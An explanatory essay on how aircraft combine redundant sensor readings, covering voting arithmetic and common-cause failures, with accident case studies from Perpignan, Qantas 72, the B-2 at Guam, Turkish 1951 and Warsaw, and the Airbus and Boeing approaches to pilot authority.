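### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a sensor has only two outputs, "danger" and "no danger". When there is no danger, it signals "danger" with probability *p*. When there is danger, it signals "no danger" with probability *q*. Assume for now that faults in different sensors are independent.

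If each sensor errs independently with probability *p*, a trigger that needs signals from two sensors activates falsely with probability *p*², because both must be wrong at once. But it misses an emergency if either sensor fails, which has a probability of nearly 2*p*. If a signal from either sensor is enough, the probability of a false activation is nearly 2*p* and the probability of a missed emergency is *p*². With three sensors, of which any two are enough, each kind of error has a probability of about 3*p*², because three different pairs could be wrong together.

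| Rule | False activation | If *p* = 0.001 | False rejection | If *q* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *p* | 1 in 1,000 | *q* | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, both must signal | *p*² | 1 in a million | 2*q* − *q*² | 2 in 1,000 |
| Two, either is enough | 2*p* − *p*² | 2 in 1,000 | *q*² | 1 in a million |
| Three, any two are enough | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3 in a million | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 3 in a million |

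With two sensors, a designer can make one type of error much rarer only by making the other about twice as common, a trade-off similar to that of moving a threshold. Adding a third sensor reduces both types of error, by a factor of more than 300 in this example.

Whether a trigger should act when either of two sensors shows danger, or only when both do, depends on what the trigger is for and so on whether a false activation or a missed one is worse. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) applies this reasoning to the MAX. If MCAS protected the aircraft from stalling, it would be natural for it to act when either vane showed a high angle. If it only corrected the feel of the column, a missed activation would matter little, and it should act only when both did. Bergstra and Burgess also argue for a third vane, since a majority vote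 would keep MCAS running after a single failure and pilots would less often have to trim by hand.

### When faults share a cause

Multiplying *p* by *p* is correct only if the faults are unrelated. The sensors on one aircraft are often the same model. They fly through the same cloud, and the same mechanics wash and calibrate them. One event can therefore disable several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

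Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's faults come from causes that affect all the sensors at once. Of the 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault, 1 in 10,000 is then shared and 9 in 10,000 belongs to that sensor alone. The two-of-three rule fails if the shared cause occurs, or if two sensors happen to fail separately:

0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000102

This is about 1 in 10,000, 34 times the figure for unrelated faults. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding more sensors of the same kind would reduce it very little. The next table gives the errors per million occasions, which are the same for false activations and false rejections.

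| Share of faults with a common cause | One sensor | Two of three | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 102 | 100 |

If each sensor is wrong one time in 1,000 and the faults are unrelated, going from three sensors to five makes a wrong majority vote 300 times rarer. If a tenth of the faults share a cause, adding the two sensors makes almost no difference. Even if only 3 faults in 1,000 share a cause, a two-of-three vote is wrong twice as often as it would be with unrelated faults.

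The one-tenth figure is illustrative. The real share of faults with a common cause is hard to measure, because designers remove the common causes they know about and the others appear only in service. Voting is still worthwhile, since even in the bottom row three sensors are about ten times more reliable than one. But anyone who quotes three in a million in a safety case has to show that the faults are unrelated.

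### Two frozen vanes at Perpignan

On 27 November 2008 an XL Airways Germany A320 took off from Perpignan, in southern France, for checks its lease required before the airline returned it. Workers preparing the aircraft for repainting had rinsed it with water without shielding its angle-of-attack vanes. Water got inside vanes 1 and 2 and later froze. France's investigators, quoted in a case study by the pilot and writer James Albright, found that both vanes had stuck at almost identical values until the end of the flight. Vane 3 still moved freely.

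The crew wanted to check that the computers would prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly. In normal operation, the A320's computers calculate the angle of attack for this protection from vanes 1 and 2, provided that neither differs too much from the average of all three. At about 3,000 feet, the pilots let the speed fall and waited for the protection to lower the nose. Vanes 1 and 2 were frozen and kept showing a safe angle, so the computers did nothing. The correct reading from vane 3 had no influence on the protection, so this was a false rejection.

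The stall warning did sound, because it responds to the highest valid reading. In effect, the aircraft needed two signals to move the controls but only one to warn the pilots. This makes sense, since a false warning normally does less harm than a false control movement. But the warning came only when the aircraft was already close to stalling. The crew added full power, which pushed the nose up. The automatic trim had already moved the stabiliser fully nose-up during the slowdown, and the pilots did not move it back. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people aboard.

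The vanes were only part of the cause. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report, the crew lacked training and experience in check flights and did the low-speed test at a relatively low altitude. They could have started much higher and stopped at a speed worked out beforehand, whether or not the protection activated. But they had no way of knowing that the protection was inoperative, and the computers missed the fault because vanes 1 and 2 agreed.

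### The same fault with the opposite result

Six years later, frozen vanes caused a false activation, which Germany's accident investigation bureau described in an interim report (BFU, 2015). On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao in the rain with 109 people aboard. All three of its vanes were the same model. About eight minutes after take-off, at around 19,500 feet and an outside temperature of −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees, an ordinary angle for a climb, and stayed there for an hour and a half.

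The computers compare the angle with a limit, which falls as the aircraft flies faster because a wing stalls at a smaller angle near the speed of sound. As the aircraft accelerated, the limit fell to the frozen reading. At 8:03:52, when the limit was 4.2 degrees, the co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on the airspeed scale, disconnected the autopilot. The calculated angle was 0.3 degrees above the limit, so the protection immediately lowered the nose.

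The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose kept falling, from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it. The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute when the captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back. This stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, after the aircraft had lost roughly 4,000 feet. The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

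By this time the computers had also rejected the one good vane. They compare each vane's reading with the average of all three and discard the data unit whose vane differs from it by too much. If two vanes are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, which is 1 degree from each stuck vane and 2 degrees from the correct one. Whenever two vanes agree on a wrong value, the correct vane is twice as far from the average as either of them, so it crosses the rejection threshold first. On this flight it did so about a minute after the nose began to drop.

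The crew spent nearly an hour looking for the cause. They confirmed from the aircraft's attitude and engine power that the airspeed was right, but found no procedure that fitted. The aircraft's fault-reporting system listed a problem with vane 3, the only one that was working. Technicians on the ground, texting with the crew, suggested switching off the data unit connected to that vane if necessary. The crew tried this, saw no change, and switched the unit back on. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 8:59 the crew switched off data unit 2. This left the flight control computers with a single accepted source, so the computers changed to a simpler mode without the protection. The aircraft then flew normally again, and nobody was hurt.

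At Perpignan the aircraft slowed down, its limit stayed well above the frozen reading, and the protection never acted. Over Spain the aircraft sped up, the limit fell below the reading, and the protection acted when it wasn't needed. A stuck sensor can therefore cause either error, depending on what the aircraft does next. Making the trigger more or less sensitive reduces one error but increases the other.

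In December 2014 Airbus told pilots to respond to this situation by switching off two of the three data units, which removes the protection. It warned that as speed increased, the nose-down movement might continue even with the stick fully back. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure compulsory the next day. The manufacturer of the vanes later examined them and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage, but ice would have left no trace.

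Airliners from other makers have similar trouble with ice. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*, reported that the FAA proposed a rule on 18 August 2026 for older Boeing 737s (the -300, -400 and -500). The proposal followed false stick-shaker warnings on MD-90 airliners, which use related vanes. The warnings came as the aircraft accelerated to cruising speed at the top of the climb, the stage at which the protection on the Lufthansa flight also became active. The FAA concluded that heavy moisture on the ground can enter a vane's pivot and freeze there before or after take-off, because some sensors do not produce enough heat.

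The proposal would require airlines to fit new heaters to both the left and right vanes and to test them repeatedly. It would cover 133 aircraft registered in the United States, at about $2,125 each for the heaters and up to $109,883 more where the aircraft needs other changes. Comments closed on 2 October. The new heaters would address the shared cause, whereas a third vane with the same weak heating would have frozen in the same weather.

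### One bad unit that passed the filter

In the next case, one unit sent false data while the others worked correctly, and the computers had a flawed way of comparing them. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data units, which process readings such as airspeed and angle of attack and send them to other systems. Shortly after 12:40 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received stall and overspeed warnings together, though the two conditions rarely occur at the same time.

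Two minutes later the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 seriously. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

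The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) spent three years on the investigation. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains the logic that failed:

1. The flight control computers checked the three angle-of-attack values against one another.
2. If all three were consistent, the computers used the average of values 1 and 2.
3. If value 1 or value 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers ignored the new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.
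4. If another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the false value could get through.

The third step handled single spikes well, since most faults of that kind disappear within a second. Its designers had not planned for a unit that produced repeated spikes, and the computers responded to spikes 1.2 seconds apart as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

The averaging in the second step made this possible. If unit 1 reports 50 degrees while the other two report 2, the average of units 1 and 2 is 26 degrees, but the middle of the three values is still 2. A rule that always took the middle value would have ignored any number of spikes from one unit. Averaging does cancel some of the error when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, because it uses a vane on each side of the nose. Airbus later redesigned the logic so that, according to the ATSB, bad data from any one of the three units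 cannot affect it.

The voting arithmetic assumes a perfect comparison at every moment. A real system also needs rules for how long a disagreement must last before the system rejects a sensor, what data to use in the meantime and when to accept the sensor again. Each rule can contain a mistake that calculations of sensor reliability won't reveal. Airbus reviewed, simulated and tested this design in 1991 and 1992 without finding the flaw. The ATSB judged that the developers had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit.

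The ATSB classed the failure as hazardous and found one such event in more than 28 million flight hours. The standard allows one in 10 million, so the design still met it after the accident, though a single event is weak evidence for a rate.

Investigators never established what upset the data unit. It had apparently labelled the value of another measurement as an angle. The ATSB examined software errors, hardware faults, interference and a nearby naval radio station, and found each unlikely. A high-energy atmospheric particle remained possible, but the evidence was insufficient. The same unit had behaved in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006. The unit's self-tests flagged its attitude and navigation data as invalid but passed the angle of attack and airspeed as good, so the crew saw a message about the wrong half of the unit.

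### Twenty-four sensors and a wet calibration

The B-2, an American stealth bomber, cannot fly without its computers. Like the A330's, they depend on air data, but the B-2 gets this data from 24 sensors that measure air pressure through openings in its skin. On 23 February 2008, a B-2 crashed seconds after take-off from Guam, in the western Pacific. Both pilots ejected, and the Air Force lost a $1.4 billion aircraft.

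*The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a briefing by NASA's safety chief and his deputy, reconstructs the sequence from the Air Force's findings. Guam's humid air had let moisture into three of the sensors. An hour before take-off, the aircraft displayed a message that the sensors needed calibration. Technicians followed the published procedure, which adjusted the three wet sensors until their readings looked right, and the message disappeared. Shortly before take-off, the crew switched on the heaters, as their checklist required. The sensors dried out, and the adjustment that had cancelled the effect of the water now made their readings wrong.

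The altimeter was off by 136 feet. During the take-off run, a yellow air-data caution light came on for several seconds. The crew continued because the indicated speed was above the speed for deciding whether to stop, but the true speed was 12 knots lower than indicated. As the bomber left the ground, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the air were striking the wing from above, and pulled the nose up 30 degrees. The aircraft was too slow and too low to recover.

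The other 21 sensors were dry. After calibration the three bad ones disagreed with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*, but the flight computers still used a speed and an angle that the bad data had distorted. Having many sensors is no protection if the logic lets a few of them distort the result. The calibration had also removed the one early sign of trouble, because it made the readings agree with a reference by permanently correcting for a temporary condition.

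A few maintainers at the base knew how to prevent this. In 2006 they had noticed the moisture and begun switching the heaters on before calibrating. Major General Floyd Carpenter, the president of the accident board, told Stars and Stripes that maintainers used the method only sporadically because some knew about it and others did not. It was never added to the written procedure, partly because supervisors considered the calibration a minor altimeter adjustment. The Air Force now requires crews to turn the heaters on first.

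### An error inside the computer

Better or more varied sensors would not have stopped a JetBlue A320 from pitching down on 30 October 2025, because the reported cause was corrupted data in a flight control computer. Investigators have not reported a faulty sensor. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancun to Newark, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reposted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

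The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes an early notice in which the investigators said the event likely happened during a switch between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the source and replaced it.

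On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness affected one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC) when it ran a recent software version, L104. In the worst case, the aircraft could move its elevators violently enough to exceed its structural strength. The same day, EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. For most aircraft, this meant returning to the previous version, L103+. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, about 545 of them under the FAA's order. Within days, fewer than 100 still needed the modification, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

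A fast-moving particle can hit a memory cell and turn a 0 into a 1. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), a software safety engineer's account of the incident, explains that special memory can correct a flipped digit but does not cover data inside the processor. The main defence is therefore to run the same calculation in three separate channels and use the majority result. Engineers can add further protection in software. On the A380's landing gear, Daniels and colleagues stored every critical value three times, one copy with all its digits reversed, so that the program could find a corrupted copy and restore it.

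Voting suits this kind of fault unusually well. One particle strikes one chip, so errors in separate channels are nearly independent and unlikely to coincide. But voting protects only the data that pass through it. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check and that had too little backup protection in the software. He acknowledges that this is a guess, and the official investigation was still open when he published it in May 2026.

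The case also shows a common cause on a larger scale. Because thousands of aircraft ran identical software, they all had the same weakness, and airlines could remove it over a weekend. EASA's order remained in force, and in April 2026 EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) set out a replacement that would keep the order's requirements and also allow other unaffected computers.

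### Different evidence, plausibility and "don't know"

The cases suggest that one alternative to fitting more of the same sensor is to use evidence that fails for different reasons. Angle of attack, for example, can be estimated without a vane by subtracting the angle of the aircraft's climb or descent from the angle of its nose. Motion sensors inside the aircraft supply this estimate, and ice on the nose does not affect them. On the Lufthansa flight, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon while the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet a minute. At about seven-tenths of the speed of sound, that is a downward path of roughly 5.5 degrees, so the true angle of attack was about 2 degrees. The frozen vanes still showed 4.5 degrees.

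Adding a second kind of sensor lowers the share of faults with a common cause. Under the earlier table's assumptions, cutting that share from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the two-of-three error rate from 102 to 13 per million. Adding two more identical sensors would not reduce it nearly as much. Nuclear early warning systems use the same idea, called dual phenomenology, by checking for both infrared and radar evidence of an attack.

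Different kinds of sensor also disagree when nothing is wrong. The estimate from the Lufthansa figures would be inaccurate in turbulence, when the air is moving up or down, so a designer has to allow a wider margin before treating a difference as a fault. Readings that seem independent can also depend on the same sensor, as the 737 MAX's airspeed displays depended on its angle-of-attack vanes.

A plausibility check, like the one the 737 MAX 10 runs on each vane, needs no second sensor. A working vane trembles constantly in the airflow, so one that holds the same value for an hour and a half is almost certainly stuck, however many others agree with it. Airbus later added monitoring to the A320 family's computers to detect when several vanes are blocked at once. On Guam, comparing the altimeter reading with the known height of the runway would have revealed the 136-foot error, but the crew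 missed it because no sign there gave the runway's height.

These checks can discard a true reading if it is unusual enough. A violent gust can change the angle of attack very quickly, and a check that rejects every sudden jump would withhold that reading from the protection system when the aircraft needs it. Engineers also have to anticipate the fault. The Qantas filter was a plausibility check, and it failed on a pattern that nobody had anticipated.

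The remaining option is to let the system report "don't know". Bergstra and Burgess allow three results: the angle is too high, it is not too high, or the sensors are out of order. With two sensors and the earlier figures, the system gives a wrong answer in either direction about once in a million occasions, and "don't know" about twice in a thousand. Both two-sensor rules in the first table do worse because they turn every disagreement into a yes or a no.

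The improvement disappears if the sensors are wrong together, because they then agree and the system never outputs "don't know". If a tenth of faults are shared, the rate of wrong answers returns to 1 in 10,000. So "don't know" works best when the system also uses different kinds of evidence, which can disagree even when identical sensors share a fault.

The designer can also require all three vanes to agree and switch the protection off when they don't. This rule would have caught the faults at Perpignan and over Spain, where ice froze two of the three vanes and the third was still correct. The Perpignan crew would then have known that the protection they meant to demonstrate was off. But the rule would also have switched the protection off whenever a single vane failed, about 3 times in 1,000 on the earlier figures, while a majority vote would have kept it working.

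Whether losing the automatic function is acceptable depends on the safe default, the state the system returns to when its data are unusable. Losing MCAS matters little, and a trained crew can also fly an A320 safely without its automatic protection, as the Lufthansa pilots did for the last 50 minutes of their flight. A B-2 has no safe default because it cannot stay in the air without computers that need air data. Engineers therefore have to keep such an aircraft's data good, and the Air Force's remedy was to switch on a heater before calibration.

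## Logic that mistakes the aircraft's state

An aircraft's computers need to know some things that no sensor can measure directly, such as whether the aircraft has landed. They infer this from other measurements, such as landing gear compression, wheel speed, or the height above the ground given by a radio altimeter. After touchdown, an airliner's automation may cut engine power, raise panels on the wings to destroy lift, and let the pilots reverse the engines' thrust. Any of these can cause a crash if it happens in the air.

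Such a rule can fail even when the code runs as written, because the mistake is in how the rule derives the aircraft's state from the sensor readings. In two of the three accidents below, the readings behind the wrong conclusion were correct.

### Leveson's account of accidents

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures, in which one part's failure leads to another's. On this view, safety comes from reliable parts, and analysts can estimate a system's risk by combining its parts' failure rates. Nancy Leveson (2019), a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this assumption obsolete in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. She argues that in complex systems "the components can be 100% reliable but the system can be unsafe", because the danger may lie in how the components interact.

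Leveson describes a planned test on Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. A pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software had a rule for choosing a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and nothing had broken. The rule made sense in combat, but the software had no exception for tests.

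Leveson's alternative comes from control engineering. A controller, which may be a thermostat, a flight computer, a pilot or a regulator, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the results. In the 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson adds that every controller needs a model of the process that covers its current state and how it will respond to commands. A thermostat's model may be little more than the room temperature, while a pilot's includes the weather, the runway and what the automation is doing. Accidents can happen when the model is wrong, even if each command would have been right had the model been accurate.

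A controller that mistakes the aircraft's state can fail dangerously in four ways. It may give a command that is unsafe in the real situation, withhold one that the situation requires, give one at the wrong time, or end one too soon or too late. The first two correspond to false activation and false rejection.

This account is broad enough to fit almost any accident after it happens, and it gives no probability to a certifier who has to decide whether a failure is rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Leveson replies that such figures assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. A rule that gives the wrong result for light landings on wet runways will do so whenever those conditions recur, however good its sensors are. The account is therefore more useful for finding dangerous situations than for estimating how often they will arise.

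### Turkish Airlines 1951: landing at 2,000 feet

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 135 people aboard. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's journey to the ground and back. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the right one. At about 2,000 feet, the left altimeter was reading −8 feet.

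In the last moments of an automatic landing, the autothrottle cuts power to idle while the nose comes up. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) gives the conditions for this mode, called "retard flare":

- The radio height is below 27 feet.
- The flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
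- The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

The false height had satisfied the first condition, and the last became true when the aircraft began to follow the glide path, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. The autothrottle then reduced the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were landing. The right autopilot still had the correct height and kept following the beam, raising the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed. The idle engines and rising nose brought the aircraft towards a stall.

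The crew had reason to expect low power. Air traffic controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it met the glide path from above and had to slow down and descend. The pilots' displays showed "RETARD", but nobody reacted as the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. The stick shaker started at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back. The crew applied full power nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled, about 350 feet above the ground. It crashed in a field, killing nine people, including all three pilots.

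The right altimeter was a backup for the left, but the autothrottle would switch to it only if the left system marked its data as unusable. The left system had marked −8 feet as normal because that value fell within the permitted range of −20 to 2,500 feet. But the altimeter of a 737 on the ground reads between −2 and −6 feet, so −8 was implausible even for a parked aircraft.

Comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the error. From 2006, Boeing delivered new 737s with software that blocked retard flare if the altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had another manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use the software. In tests, the Dutch Safety Board found that the comparison did not always prevent retard flare.

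In 2004, Boeing's safety review board had discussed two flights on which the same mode started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, because such a fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and the pilots had enough warnings to recover. Crews had recovered from the earlier events. But Boeing estimated that in 2008 altimeters on this generation of 737s gave a false height without a failure warning 456 times, or about once every 17,500 flight hours.

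The Dutch investigators also criticised the crew for continuing the approach below 1,000 feet with the landing checklist unfinished, against the airline's rules, and for not monitoring the speed. Had the pilots watched the speed, they could have saved the aircraft. But as with MCAS, the manufacturer had relied on the crew to correct an action that the software should not have taken.

### Lufthansa 2904: no landing on the runway

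The error at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 was in the opposite direction. A Lufthansa A320 with 70 people aboard touched down in heavy rain, and its logic blocked the equipment that would have helped it stop.

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. Reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could rise only if both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both legs were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate rule, which also depended on wheel speed.

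The designers had good reason to be strict. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died.

Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the Lufthansa pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the runway | Event |
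|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main wheels touch at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 | 1,028 m | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | Pilots select full reverse, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | Left leg registers contact at 154 knots |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully raised |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Full reverse thrust |
| 31 | About 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. The training captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

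The left leg was not compressed enough for the logic to register a landing, so the system blocked the pilots' command for reverse thrust. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kilograms, and at least 12,600 of that, roughly a fifth, had to be on the main wheels before the legs would register a landing. At that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the weight. The rule was circular because the spoilers are meant to remove this lift, but they could not deploy until enough of it had gone. The wheel-speed condition did not help either, because the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water from the start.

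Other evidence on board pointed to a landing. The radio altimeter read zero at first contact and stayed within 2 feet of zero afterward. The nose wheel was down, and the pilots had selected reverse thrust. The logic was partly right, since the left leg was barely loaded, if it was touching at all. But it allowed only two states, "in the air" and "landed", and for nine seconds neither fully described the aircraft.

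The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. Between the left leg's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.95 metres per second each second. Starting from first contact at 87.5 metres per second, the same deceleration would have needed

87.5² ÷ (2 × 1.95) ≈ 1,960 metres

The aircraft would then have stopped about 70 metres before the end of the runway. A similar calculation suggests that, even with the delay, it would also have stopped in time without the 18-knot tailwind. The cockpit wind display had shown a tailwind above the aircraft's limit, and the Main Commission criticised the crew for not using it and for not abandoning the landing. The withheld spoilers and reversers therefore probably caused the overrun, but only because the earlier choices had used up the spare runway.

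### The F-35A at Eielson: on the ground in flight

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A fighter took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, and its nose gear failed to retract properly. The base's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* attributes this to frozen water in the hydraulic fluid. The pilot worked through several checklists, spoke to engineers on a conference call, and then tried to straighten the nose wheel. According to the accident board's full report, this included touching the runway and taking off again twice.

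During these attempts, ice formed inside the struts of the main landing gear and stopped them from extending fully. A strut shortens under the aircraft's weight, so the jet uses its length to detect whether the wheels are carrying a load. All the valid weight-on-wheels sensors indicated that the jet was on the ground. The computers then switched to the ground control law, the rules for turning the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces during ground operation. Because the jet was in the air, where it needs a different law, it became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected successfully.

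The sensors correctly detected that the struts were short. A short strut normally means there is weight on the wheels, but this time the cause was ice. A radar altimeter, or motion sensors showing a climb, could have exposed the error. Airspeed alone could not have, because a jet also travels at flying speed on the runway just before take-off and just after landing.

The accident board noted that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had warned about these sensors in extreme cold in its 2024 guidance. It thought that if the engineers on the call from the ground had consulted that guidance, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go.

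### Why more sensors do not cure it

Voting cannot help when the readings are correct but the rule that interprets them is wrong. Ten sensors on the left leg at Warsaw would all have shown too little compression, and ten more on the F-35's frozen struts would have given the same reading as the existing ones. In common-cause terms, the shared fraction of failures is 100 percent, because the rule itself is the cause. Turkish 1951 is a partial exception because its second altimeter was correct, and comparing the two would probably have prevented the power cut.

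Using different kinds of evidence is better, but going by a simple majority of them would not have been enough. The next table shows what three kinds of evidence would have indicated in each case. Nobody has published the F-35's wheel speeds, but the wheels could still have been spinning after the touch-and-go.

| Evidence | Turkish 1951 on approach | Lufthansa 2904 after first contact | F-35A after lifting off again |
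|---|---|---|---|
| Both main legs compressed | Air | Air | Ground |
| Radio height | Ground (left altimeter) | Ground | Air |
| Wheel speed | Air | Air | Possibly ground |
| Majority | Air | Air | Possibly ground |
| Actual state | Air | Ground, on one side | Air |

A majority vote among the sensors would have been right for Turkish 1951 at Amsterdam, wrong for Lufthansa at Warsaw and possibly wrong for the F-35. Relying on radio height alone would have worked for Lufthansa and saved the F-35, but it failed at Amsterdam. If the A320's spoilers had risen whenever a single radio altimeter read zero, a false reading like the one on the Turkish aircraft could have raised them in flight.

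### What the designer has to specify

Leveson's method, set out in the 2011 book, starts with the action and works back to the sensors. The analyst asks in what real situations each command would be dangerous, then what feedback could lead the controller to give it there. Cutting an airliner's power is dangerous at any height from which it cannot glide to a normal landing. The autothrottle would do this if the left altimeter sent a false low height marked as valid. An analyst can identify the Amsterdam accident scenario this way without needing a failure rate.

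Boeing's 2004 review shows that identifying a danger isn't enough. The designer also has to decide how much evidence the automation needs before each action. If the autothrottle doesn't cut the power just before touchdown, a pilot can pull the levers back by hand, so it makes sense to require every available piece of evidence before starting this power reduction, called retard flare. A similar rule makes sense for the F-35, because a jet that keeps its in-flight control law for a few seconds too long on the runway is probably in much less danger than one that loses it in the air.

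A single "on the ground" signal shared by several functions cannot reflect these differences. The A320 already had separate conditions for its spoilers, reversers and brakes. At Warsaw, mistaking a landed aircraft for an airborne one could be fatal, and so could the reverse, so requiring more evidence would not have solved the problem.

One solution is to take a smaller action that helps produce the missing evidence. According to the A320's operating manual, the spoilers now rise by 10 degrees if one main leg is compressed and the pilots have selected reverse on at least one engine. This removes some lift, which helps the second leg compress so that the spoilers can rise fully. At Warsaw those conditions were met about four seconds after first contact, five seconds before the left leg registered as compressed. The rule adds a little risk from a bounce or a faulty leg sensor, but raising the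 spoilers only partway limits that risk.

The specification should also define which changes of state are physically possible. An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 760 feet a minute, so it takes more than two and a half minutes to come down from 2,000 feet. A sudden jump from that height to −8 feet cannot be a landing, however the data is labelled. The F-35 case is harder because the jet had just touched the runway, so a change to the ground state had been plausible moments earlier. Its logic would also have needed a condition, such as a sustained climb, for leaving that state even if the struts stayed short.

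Software can also act on a false signal after the signal has ended. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, probably crashed because its leg sensors gave a brief false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, and the software shut down the engines when it began using the sensor data 40 metres above the surface. The software was required to ignore such signals, but according to Dr. Dobb's, the requirement did not describe them, so the programmers did not handle them properly. No flight data confirm this cause, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, but the review board found the evidence for it compelling.

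The designer has to specify what the automation does when sensor readings conflict. If the two altimeters disagree, the autothrottle can keep the selected speed and leave the pilots to reduce power at touchdown, but it should also alert them to the disagreement. The Turkish crew saw "RETARD", which correctly named the mode but seemed normal for an aircraft that needed to slow down. An alert that the altimeters disagreed would have given the pilots a reason to question the power setting, provided their manuals explained that the autothrottle depended on the left one.

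## Airbus and Boeing on whether automation may override the pilot

Even with well-checked sensors, a designer has to decide what happens when the computers and the pilot command opposite movements. Airbus and Boeing, which build nearly all the large airliners flying in the West, have a reputation for opposite answers. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals through computers to the control surfaces, so the manufacturer can set limits in the software. Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft have hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the automation is working normally. Boeing's have soft limits, which warn and resist but give way if the pilot pushes hard enough.

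### The stated principles

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reproduces an FAA summary of each company's principles. Boeing's list begins with the pilot's final authority over the aircraft. Boeing also holds that automation should help pilots without replacing them, and that designers should prefer simplicity to redundancy and redundancy to automation.

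The Airbus list does not mention final authority. According to the list, automation should keep the aircraft inside its normal flight envelope, the safe range of speeds, angles and loads. Within that range, automation must not work against the pilot unless safety absolutely requires it. In an emergency, it should let the pilot use the full safe envelope.

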